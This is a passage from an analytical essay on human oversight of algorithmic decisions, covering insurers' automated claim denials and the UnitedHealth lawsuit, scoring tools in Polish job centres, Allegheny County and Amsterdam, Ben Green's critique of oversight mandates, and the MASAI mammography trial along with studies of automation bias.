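Appeals against Cigna were slow too. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received a $350 bill for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal against a PxDx denial.

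The lawsuit alleges that about 90% of appealed nH Predict denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The 90% figure, which some people now quote as an "error rate", therefore covers only the 20 appealed denials and not the other 9,980. The American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No* also cautions that reversals do not match error rates exactly. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the denials look worse than they are, but some of the patients with the best cases may be too ill to try.

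Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are less extreme. According to Potter, insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023. About 12% of these denials were appealed, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore overturned at least 300,000 denials, nearly one in ten. These figures cover every kind of care, whether or not an algorithm was involved, so they cannot show what nH Predict contributed.

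An insurer can profit from wrongful denials if few people challenge them. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, told ProPublica that it makes financial sense to deny every claim and see "which ones come back on appeal". A patient's appeal is supposed to catch the mistakes that a reviewer misses. When objecting is a burden for both the reviewer and the patient, the software's original result usually stands.

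### The lawsuit in late 2026

The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle, became the lead plaintiffs in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth in November 2023. The company had paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. They are also suing on behalf of other members, but the court has not yet decided whether the case can go ahead as a class action.

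In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws they relied on. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract. UnitedHealth's policy documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court will therefore ask who made them, not whether each patient needed more care. Even a sensible decision could break that promise if the software had really made it.

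The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to do and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or data. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This suggests that the forecasts contributed to the increase, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, which may explain part of it.

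In May, the magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, planned for the case to be ready for trial around December 2027 (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). She then extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October and asked both sides to propose new dates for later stages (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). She also let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the "filed-rate" doctrine, which can block challenges to prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The defence matters because one way the plaintiffs measure their loss is by how much they overpaid for a service they did not get (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026).

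Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists two similar suits, one against Cigna over PxDx, filed in California in July 2023, and one against Humana, another naviHealth client, filed in Kentucky that December. In September 2026 Potter wrote that both companies were still fighting the suits.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which took effect in January 2025, bars health plans from letting AI or other software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another qualified clinician must decide, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. The law covers any "algorithm" or "software tool", so a system like PxDx is not exempt just because it is only a list of rules. The law also forbids tools that base their results solely on data about groups of other patients.

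Other states have followed with different wording. Texas bars software from making a denial, even in part. Nebraska only forbids insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial. Arizona's law, in force since mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent judgement.

It is hard to tell how much these laws change, because the number of denials does not show how clinicians reached them. The history of PxDx is a reason for caution, since California already required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims when Cigna's doctors were spending 1.2 seconds on each. SB 1120 is more specific, but it sets no minimum time per case and no limit on how many cases a clinician may decide in a day. Regulators would have to inspect insurers' logs to find out whether anyone reads the files.

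State laws probably also have little force over Medicare Advantage plans, for the same reason that Judge Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth. Federal rules fill part of the gap. Since 2024 these plans have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria, and officials have told insurers that an algorithm may assist with a decision but that the decision must be based on the individual patient's circumstances.

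The federal government has begun to use AI for similar reviews in traditional Medicare, which had seldom required approval in advance. A six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) started in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private contractors use AI to help review requests for a short list of treatments that officials consider prone to waste or misuse, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. The government has promised that a licensed clinician will make the final decision on any refusal.

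The contractors earn a share of the spending they prevent, much as naviHealth's founders once offered insurers a share of the savings. The government adjusts the payments for the quality of their work, which should help. But a clinician whose employer earns more when she refuses a request has reason to expect her employer to question her approvals. To judge whether the promised human review is meaningful, outsiders would need to know how long clinicians spend on each refusal, how often they reject the software's suggestion and how many refusals are later reversed.

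### Did the insurers use their staff merely as means?

If ProPublica's account is right, Cigna needed its doctors' licences but made almost no use of their medical knowledge. Whether this wronged the doctors is less clear, because they knew what they were signing. Cigna may therefore pass O'Neill's consent test with the doctors, but it does worse with the patients. It sent van Terheyden a letter, with a doctor's name on it, saying that his test was not medically necessary. He could not consent to the process behind that decision because the letter hid it from him.

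Cigna could have used the same software more honestly. Medicare automatically rejects claims with the wrong codes, but it does not present these rejections as medical judgements. Cigna could have told patients that their claim had failed an automatic check and invited them to send their records. That would probably have led to more appeals and reduced the savings.

The coordinators at naviHealth have a better claim that their employer used them merely as means. The company needed trained clinicians to assess patients, yet one former medical reviewer described the job as "basically not using your clinical judgment" and said it had been very different before the takeover. Another felt like "part of this gear that's turning", which is close to Wiener's complaint about people as cogs. Staff who joined to exercise their judgement had not agreed to follow a forecast, which also counts against the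 company under Kleingeld's version of the consent test. But Ross and Herman interviewed only five former employees for their story about the staff, out of a workforce in the thousands. They also had internal messages, which strengthen their case but do not establish how most coordinators were treated.

An insurer has good reason to ask about long stays, because nursing homes used to make good profits by keeping patients as long as possible, sometimes billing Medicare for unnecessary care. Perhaps the 1% target was only meant to check that the forecasts were accurate overall, and the doctors made up their own minds. If so, UnitedHealth should be able to show that coordinators often let stays run past the predicted date without harm to their careers, and that managers were as quick to question stays that seemed too short. It would also need records of how long doctors spent on each file, and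 a study comparing the forecasts with patients' recovery instead of with the day their cover ended.

The plaintiffs may soon get some of this evidence, because the March order requires UnitedHealth to produce documents, going back to November 2017, on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines its coordinators and medical directors.

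## Three public agencies: overriding a score, or refusing the system

Insurers can make money when their staff follow software too closely, but public agencies usually score people because they have too few investigators, training places or hours to treat everyone alike. Job centres in Poland, a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania and the welfare office in Amsterdam all used scores, and staff at all three could overrule them. Polish clerks hardly ever did, while the hotline's staff often did, and researchers have studied the results. In Amsterdam, the important decision was to abandon the system itself, which the city had built with great care.

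### Poland's three profiles

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer and chose the answers from fixed lists. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 permitted answers. GISWatch reports that the software scored each piece of information from 0 to 8. The total determined the person's profile, which in turn determined what help they could apply for. Like Cigna's PxDx, the system applied fixed rules and did not learn from examples.

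According to HIIG, 2% of unemployed people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. People in profile III were less likely to get help. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in that group, although many of them presumably needed help more than most.

Clerks could change the profile, but they are usually reported to have done so in about 0.6% of cases. HIIG attributes this to rules that made it difficult to move a person to another category. A clerk may also have hesitated to contradict a result that she had produced herself by entering the answers. Clerks are unlikely to have simply agreed with the software, because in the government's own evaluation 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Unemployed people could do little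 to prompt a change because they did not know how the profiling worked, though many complained afterwards through the administrative courts and procedures.

A clerk could help one person by overriding a score, but could not change which answers earned points. The tool's developers made decisions out of public view that affected everyone who came to a job centre. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* examines the values built into this supposedly neutral tool. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traces discrepancies between the algorithm and the law it was supposed to apply.

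The scheme ended because of a dispute over who had the authority to set it up. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged it in the Constitutional Court, arguing mainly that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use. The court ruled against the scheme in 2018, and the government scrapped it the following year.

### The hotline in Allegheny County

People in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, can phone a hotline if they suspect child abuse or neglect. A call screener then decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing screeners a score from 1 to 20, produced by software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

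*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the tool's two models, which were trained on reports from 2010 to 2014. They use public records on the family, including its earlier contact with welfare services and the criminal justice system. One model estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home, and the other estimates the chance that somebody will report the child again. The software converts both estimates to the 20-point scale and displays the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the screen also shows "mandatory screen-in", but the screener can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves.

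For some time after the launch, a technical fault caused the software to read some of the records as zeros, so some of the scores it displayed were too high or too low. The county disclosed the fault, which allowed the researchers to study how staff respond to wrong scores in real cases of suspected abuse. They could not ethically have created those conditions themselves. They recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had seen and done. Their analysis covered 11,802 reports, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

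If screeners had simply followed the screen, a wrong score would have had the same effect as a correct one. It did not:

- Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest.
- They screened in 66% of all the reports marked "mandatory", but 57% of those that carried the mark by mistake.
- In the 11-to-15 group, social workers went on to offer services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. The screeners' extra investigations therefore seem to have reached families who needed attention.

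The staff did take the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but they chose different ones. Among reports that merited the "mandatory" mark, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners rejected about one in three "mandatory" recommendations, while Polish clerks changed one profile in 170. The screeners may not have noticed that any score was wrong. They had heard the call and could open the family's records, including the entries that the software had read as zeros, so they may just have judged the case for themselves. Reviewers are supposed to do this, but Cigna's doctors could not without opening the patients' files. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues could not tell whether people who started later would do as well.

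The study is also limited because most of the errors were small and the researchers could not vary working conditions to find out which of them helped. The screeners often made up for a score that was too low, but when a score was too high, they mostly treated the family like any other with that score, except in the highest group. An unnecessary investigation can frighten a family, even if it ends with an apology. The rules may have contributed to this unequal protection, because a screener needed a supervisor's approval to leave a high-scoring family alone but not to investigate a low-scoring one.

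### Racial gaps with and without the staff

In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues studied how staff affected the gap between Black and white children. They compared the screeners' decisions with an imaginary policy of investigating every child the tool rated high-risk and no others. The county then sent them better data, and they redid all the calculations. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, give these corrected figures for the share of children whose cases would go to investigation:

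| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (imaginary policy) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The gap was 10.8 points smaller with staff making the decisions than it would have been under the tool alone. By this comparison, Stapleton and colleagues are right to conclude that workers reduced the algorithm's disparities. But the gap had been almost as small before the county had a tool, so the staff mainly prevented the tool from widening it. Following the tool alone would also have meant investigating 58% of all the children, considerably more than the staff did, and a stricter cut-off might have produced a different gap. The size of the gap also doesn't show which children were in danger.

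The corrected data also reversed the comparison between the tool and the staff. In the first version, the tool alone was more accurate, by 51.0% to 46.5%. In the second it was less accurate, by 48.4% to 50.4%, and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion either way. They had doubts about the measure anyway, and compare judging staff by it to scoring a player at "a game they are not actually playing". It tests how well decisions match the outcomes that the tool predicts, but screeners care about other things too, and an investigation can itself affect those outcomes.

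Access to a score can also improve staff decisions. In the field experiment described in *Better Together?* (2025), child-protection workers who had access to a risk score investigated low-risk Black and white children at more similar rates than workers without it. Seeing the score may have led them to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. Whether people and software improve each other's decisions seems to depend on the office, so an agency has to measure the effect in its own office.

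The Allegheny studies cover only the tool's first two years, but Stapleton and colleagues report that it was still in use in April 2022. De-Arteaga and colleagues were unsure about screeners who joined after the launch.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Dutch officials had particular reason to be careful, because the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of an algorithm, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare AI that, as Trouw put it, would serve citizens this time.

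When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to an investigator. The investigator may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. In 2019 the city began developing a model called Smart Check to take over the initial check for irregularities. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the incorrect applications, keep up to 125 residents a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

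The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, and flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnic background. They also chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations, which meant it could learn the investigators' prejudices as well as their skill.

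To test for bias, the city had to decide what counted as fair. Figures in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show that this choice determined which group the first version of the model appeared to treat unfairly. Of every 100 applicants without Dutch nationality, the model flagged 53, about 18 of them wrongly. Of every 100 Dutch applicants, it flagged 35, about 14 of them wrongly. The city wanted each group to bear an equal burden of needless investigation, so it compared the 18 with the 14, and by that measure the model was unfair to foreigners. But a flagged Dutch applicant was more likely to have done nothing wrong (14 out of 35, or 40%) than a flagged foreigner (18 out of 53, or about 33%), so by that measure the model was unfair to the Dutch. When groups differ in how many of their applications need investigating, closing one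 of these gaps tends to widen the other.

In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as Westerners, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

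The developers then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, until Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrongful flags. This made the model less fair to full-time parents, a group the city was not checking. Otherwise the results looked good, and internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

### The recipients' objection and the pilot

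The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and others, did not. Officials first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and its comments persuaded the developers to use fewer variables and leave out age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that reducing the model's bias would not have resolved.

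The city went ahead. In its entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, it promised "meaningful human intervention". One employee would check whether a flagged application really deserved investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit. Staff had training and written instructions to guard against automation bias. As described, this was a much stronger human check than the Polish clerk's.

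The pilot took place in 2023, from April to July according to the register and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and the results were poor:

- It flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer.
- It was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.
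- Women were 22% more likely than men to get a wrongful flag.
- Dutch nationals were now more likely than foreigners to get one, the reverse of the first test.

Lighthouse Reports can explain the first problem. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model greatly overestimated the amount of wrongdoing. A higher cut-off score could have fixed that. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Privacy law also prevented the city from handing over the applicants' data, so Lighthouse Reports depended on the city to run its tests. The city could not reproduce all its own earlier results exactly.

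The project team wanted another year to improve the model, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city's political head of social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The city had spent an estimated €500,000 on the work, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

### Who was in command?

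Groot Wassink's decision is the clearest example so far of human command. He looked at the effects of the whole system and withdrew it, rather than correcting individual applicants' scores. Cigna's executives could have done the same. Groot Wassink was able to make this decision partly because his staff had defined what would count as failure, measured it and told him about it.

Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, distinguish the strategic decision-maker, who chooses a system and its goals, from the practical decision-maker, who makes the final decision about each person. They point out that strategic decision-makers lose control of the results if practical decision-makers can do as they like. This happened to some extent in Allegheny County, where the staff's decisions produced a much smaller racial gap than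 the tool would have produced alone. Leaders choosing a system therefore need to know how staff will use it.

In Amsterdam several groups had a claim to the strategic role. Officials held most of the day-to-day power because they chose the data, the definition of fairness and the date of the pilot. Groot Wassink, a politician, could overrule them and eventually did. The elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt it was "being informed" rather than asked. The people whose applications the model would score could change some of its details but not stop it.

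Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, argues that expert oversight is not enough for systems with broad effects on society, and that society must also agree on how to trade one value against another and on who benefits and who loses. In Amsterdam, officials made such a trade-off when they chose between two kinds of fairness. Their reasons were sensible and the choice eventually became public, but neither the recipients nor their elected representatives voted on it.

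Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, now credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use, although the council had written a letter asking the city to stop. The council was right about the risk, but the city abolished the council in January 2024, two months after the pilot ended. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), the municipality's published decision, attributes this to an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly. The decision does not mention Smart Check, and the timing alone does not prove a connection.

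A successor council followed a year later. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) gave it better support and the right to offer advice unasked, and required the city's executive to consider advice that arrives on time. However, the executive appoints the members and need not follow their advice. As passed in January 2025, the rules also excluded former members of the old council, which the city said was to give other people a turn. An amendment that October, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), guarantees recipients or their representatives at least six of up to twelve seats, but the executive still makes the decisions.

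### Green's case against relying on oversight

All three agencies offered human judgement as a reason to accept their systems. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such assurances can do harm. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word precisely.

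Green's first objection is that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. Most research, much of it from laboratories, finds that they accept wrong advice and reject good advice, and that explanations from the software do not reliably help them tell the two apart. It is also odd to ask staff to catch an algorithm's mistakes when the agency usually bought it because it predicts better than they do.

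The second objection follows from the first. If oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a bad tool look safe and shifts the blame to whoever operates it. Green's example is a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives had been careless, but the chief and the software's vendors had decided that detectives should use such a system.

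Green finds a similar evasion in a 2016 judgment of the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges consult a score for the risk of reoffending when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in this case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no point in consulting one that must not change any.

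He would therefore make agencies do two things before they use an algorithm for important decisions. First, they must justify in writing why they should use one at all. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. Other uses would depend on how much discretion the decision requires and how reliable the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is reliable, software can do most of the work. In mixed cases, people should decide without the algorithm unless research shows that it helps them. An agency that promises human oversight must also produce evidence that the oversight works, starting with experiments. Second, the public or an elected body must approve the justification. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has such a rule for surveillance technology,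 which city departments cannot use until the city council approves it.

### Testing Green's proposal

Poland's case closely fits Green's account. Deciding how to help someone back to work takes discretion, many job centres thought the tool useless, and the clerk's right to change a profile gave little protection in practice. If an agency had been required to show in advance that clerks would use this right, it could hardly have done so. The Human Rights Commissioner's objection that parliament had not approved the details also resembles Green's second step.

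Allegheny County is a harder case for Green. Its officials defended the tool in the way he criticises, claiming "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their discretion. But the workers were willing, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that they made up for many of the tool's errors. Green mentions this result briefly and sets it against contrary evidence from elsewhere. It does not refute him, because he wants evidence before a tool is launched, and the county's came afterwards, partly by accident. But it suggests that laboratory tests could mislead an agency. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that screeners may treat an invented call differently from a real allegation, and Green's first experiments would use members of the public recruited online instead of screeners.

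The county also did some of what he asks. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that the county commissioned an ethical analysis before deployment and an independent evaluation afterwards. Neither was a vote by the public or its representatives.

Green also argues that even effective oversight is harmful if it makes an unjust system easier to defend. This is persuasive for a system that would be unjust even if it never made a mistake, which is roughly how the Participation Council saw Smart Check. The argument is much weaker for a system whose main fault is occasional mistakes. If the screeners in Allegheny County prevent most of the harm from wrong scores, that is a good reason to view the arrangement more favorably.

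Amsterdam did most of what Green's first step requires. It assessed the model's effects on human rights, published a description, compared it with the caseworkers and tested it before it could affect anyone. But the model passed that last test, so if the city council had voted in early 2023, it might well have approved a model that was apparently fairer and 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The pilot showed the problems, so an agency also has to keep measuring after approval, as Green recommends, and decide beforehand what results would make it stop.

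The Participation Council's lack of a vote mattered for a different reason. A year before the pilot, the council had asked whether the city should score welfare applicants at all, which is the question Green puts first. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have agreed, because its members were so afraid of another scandal. He may be right, and giving recipients a veto could block systems that would help them. But the city could have put the Participation Council's letter before the elected council and asked it to decide. That would have taken one evening's debate and might have saved most of the €535,000.

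Green's procedure also requires agencies to justify adopting an algorithm, but not to justify keeping the existing process. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers who, according to the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Green replies to this sort of worry that an agency can reject an algorithm and still make other changes. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart, who had advised the city against Smart Check, suggested software that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases, but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times.

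## Breast-cancer screening and clinicians' judgement

Amsterdam tested Smart Check on real applicants and dropped it when the results were poor. Researchers in Sweden tested software for breast-cancer screening much more thoroughly, with good results. Their trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), involved more than 100,000 women, and few systems with a human in the loop have such strong evidence. But experiments with other clinicians show that a human check can fail even when the person doing it is highly trained, can see the evidence and is free to disagree.

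### One radiologist or two

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Two radiologists who specialise in breast images normally read each mammogram, as European guidelines recommend. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries have too few of these specialists to continue doing this.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that in MASAI, software determined which mammograms got a second radiologist. The software gave each examination a risk score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. It never cleared a woman by itself, whereas under a deferral rule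 the model would have decided the easy cases alone.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual two radiologists. They then waited two years to count the "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. These tend to be aggressive. Some are new, and others are ones the radiologists missed.

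Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, sets them beside the earlier ones:

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
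| False positives (first 80,033 women) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 44% fewer | |

Reading 1,000 mammograms twice takes 2,000 readings. Cutting that by 44% leaves about 1,100, so only about one woman in ten could have had a second reader. The radiologists also found more cancers, so they found one for about every 175 readings instead of every 400.

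The trial did not establish that interval cancers fell with AI, although Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" because there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The trial was designed to check that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher. The best estimate is that it was 12% lower, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher, which narrowly meets the trial's aim.

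Each group had about 53,000 women, so radiologists with AI found roughly 75 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the gap. Otherwise, most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early will help some of these women, but others may have been overdiagnosed and treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the benefit is genuine, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That may be right, but as Sánchez points out, the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

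### Why this loop works

The radiologists had a narrow task and made the final decision. They could easily check the software's advice, because they had the images in front of them and could look at any area it marked.

The researchers could also check whether the radiologists or the software had been right by counting cancers over two years. This is a fair test of both, because a tumour grows whether or not the software flagged it. By contrast, a nursing-home stay that ends on the date naviHealth predicted may have ended only because the insurer stopped paying.

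The comparison was well chosen. The researchers compared radiologists who had the software with radiologists who did not, in an ordinary screening programme, rather than measuring the software's accuracy on its own. Natarajan and colleagues would evaluate an AI-in-the-loop system the same way. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who runs a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, praised the trial's size, random assignment and real-world setting in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026).

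The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, is a consultant in breast imaging, so the profession that would have to work with the software helped to decide how to use it and what would count as success. The labellers in Nairobi and the clerks in Polish job centres had no such influence.

Many Swedish regions have since begun to use AI in screening. Lång says there is "a rather low bar to get started", because a clinic mainly has to connect the software to its computers. This also makes it easy to install the software without measuring the results again. MASAI tested one product in one country, and the product has already changed. When researchers ran two versions on Norwegian mammograms, the newer one gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. This update was an improvement, but a later one might not be. A clinic could keep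 assigning two radiologists to mammograms that score 10 without noticing that an update had changed which women received that score.

### When the software is wrong

About 13% of the cancers in the Norwegian data scored below 10 with the software version used in MASAI. Under the MASAI rule, a single radiologist would have to find each of these cancers in a mammogram that the software had rated as lower risk.

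Cancers that the AI misses may be harder for readers to find than they would be with no software at all. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases unaided. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that a reader can take the absence of a mark as advice that there is no cancer.

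Wrong marks and ratings can mislead readers too. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image is. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, though the researchers had only simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly:

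| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The three groups in the table did about equally well when the suggestion was correct. A hospital that looked only at cases where the software was right might conclude that a novice with AI was as good as an expert, and would discover the difference only when the software was wrong.

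The experiment does not show how often this happens in practice. Real products are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and the radiologists knew that no patient would suffer from their answers. Wrong advice from people can cause the same problem. Sánchez cites another experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whichever source was named.

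Less experienced doctors may have the most to gain from AI and also the most to lose. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of software that looks for collapsed lungs, discusses Dratsch's results alongside a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most with AI. In its own results, emergency specialists improved substantially in subtle cases, so experienced doctors evidently miss things that software can find.

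Training may not be a sufficient remedy. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 44 doctors who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with advice from a language model. Those whose advice had been altered to include serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. Because all the doctors had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

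MASAI's good results do not rule out automation bias. The radiologists may have missed some cancers because of the software and found a larger number thanks to it. One way to reduce the risk is to hide the software's result until the radiologists have finished. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, that did this. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI gave the mammogram a high enough score, radiologists discussed it at a meeting, even if neither reader had been concerned. This method found more cancers than conventional reading, but it still requires two radiologists for every woman, so it doesn't offer the reduction in readings that made MASAI attractive to clinics short of staff.

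### Forty recordings of heartbeats

The software in Dratsch's experiment was wrong from time to time. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked whether doctors would notice if software that had been working well began to break down. They recruited 48 people whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they understood to be an AI system.

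The researchers said that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In fact, they had edited the advice themselves. It was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. The pictures of the sound waves in the last set came from different recordings, which was a further clue that something had gone wrong.

Half the participants saw the advice before they answered. The others had to give their own answer first and could then change it. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", which makes people think for themselves before they can rely on the machine. The researchers expected it to help.

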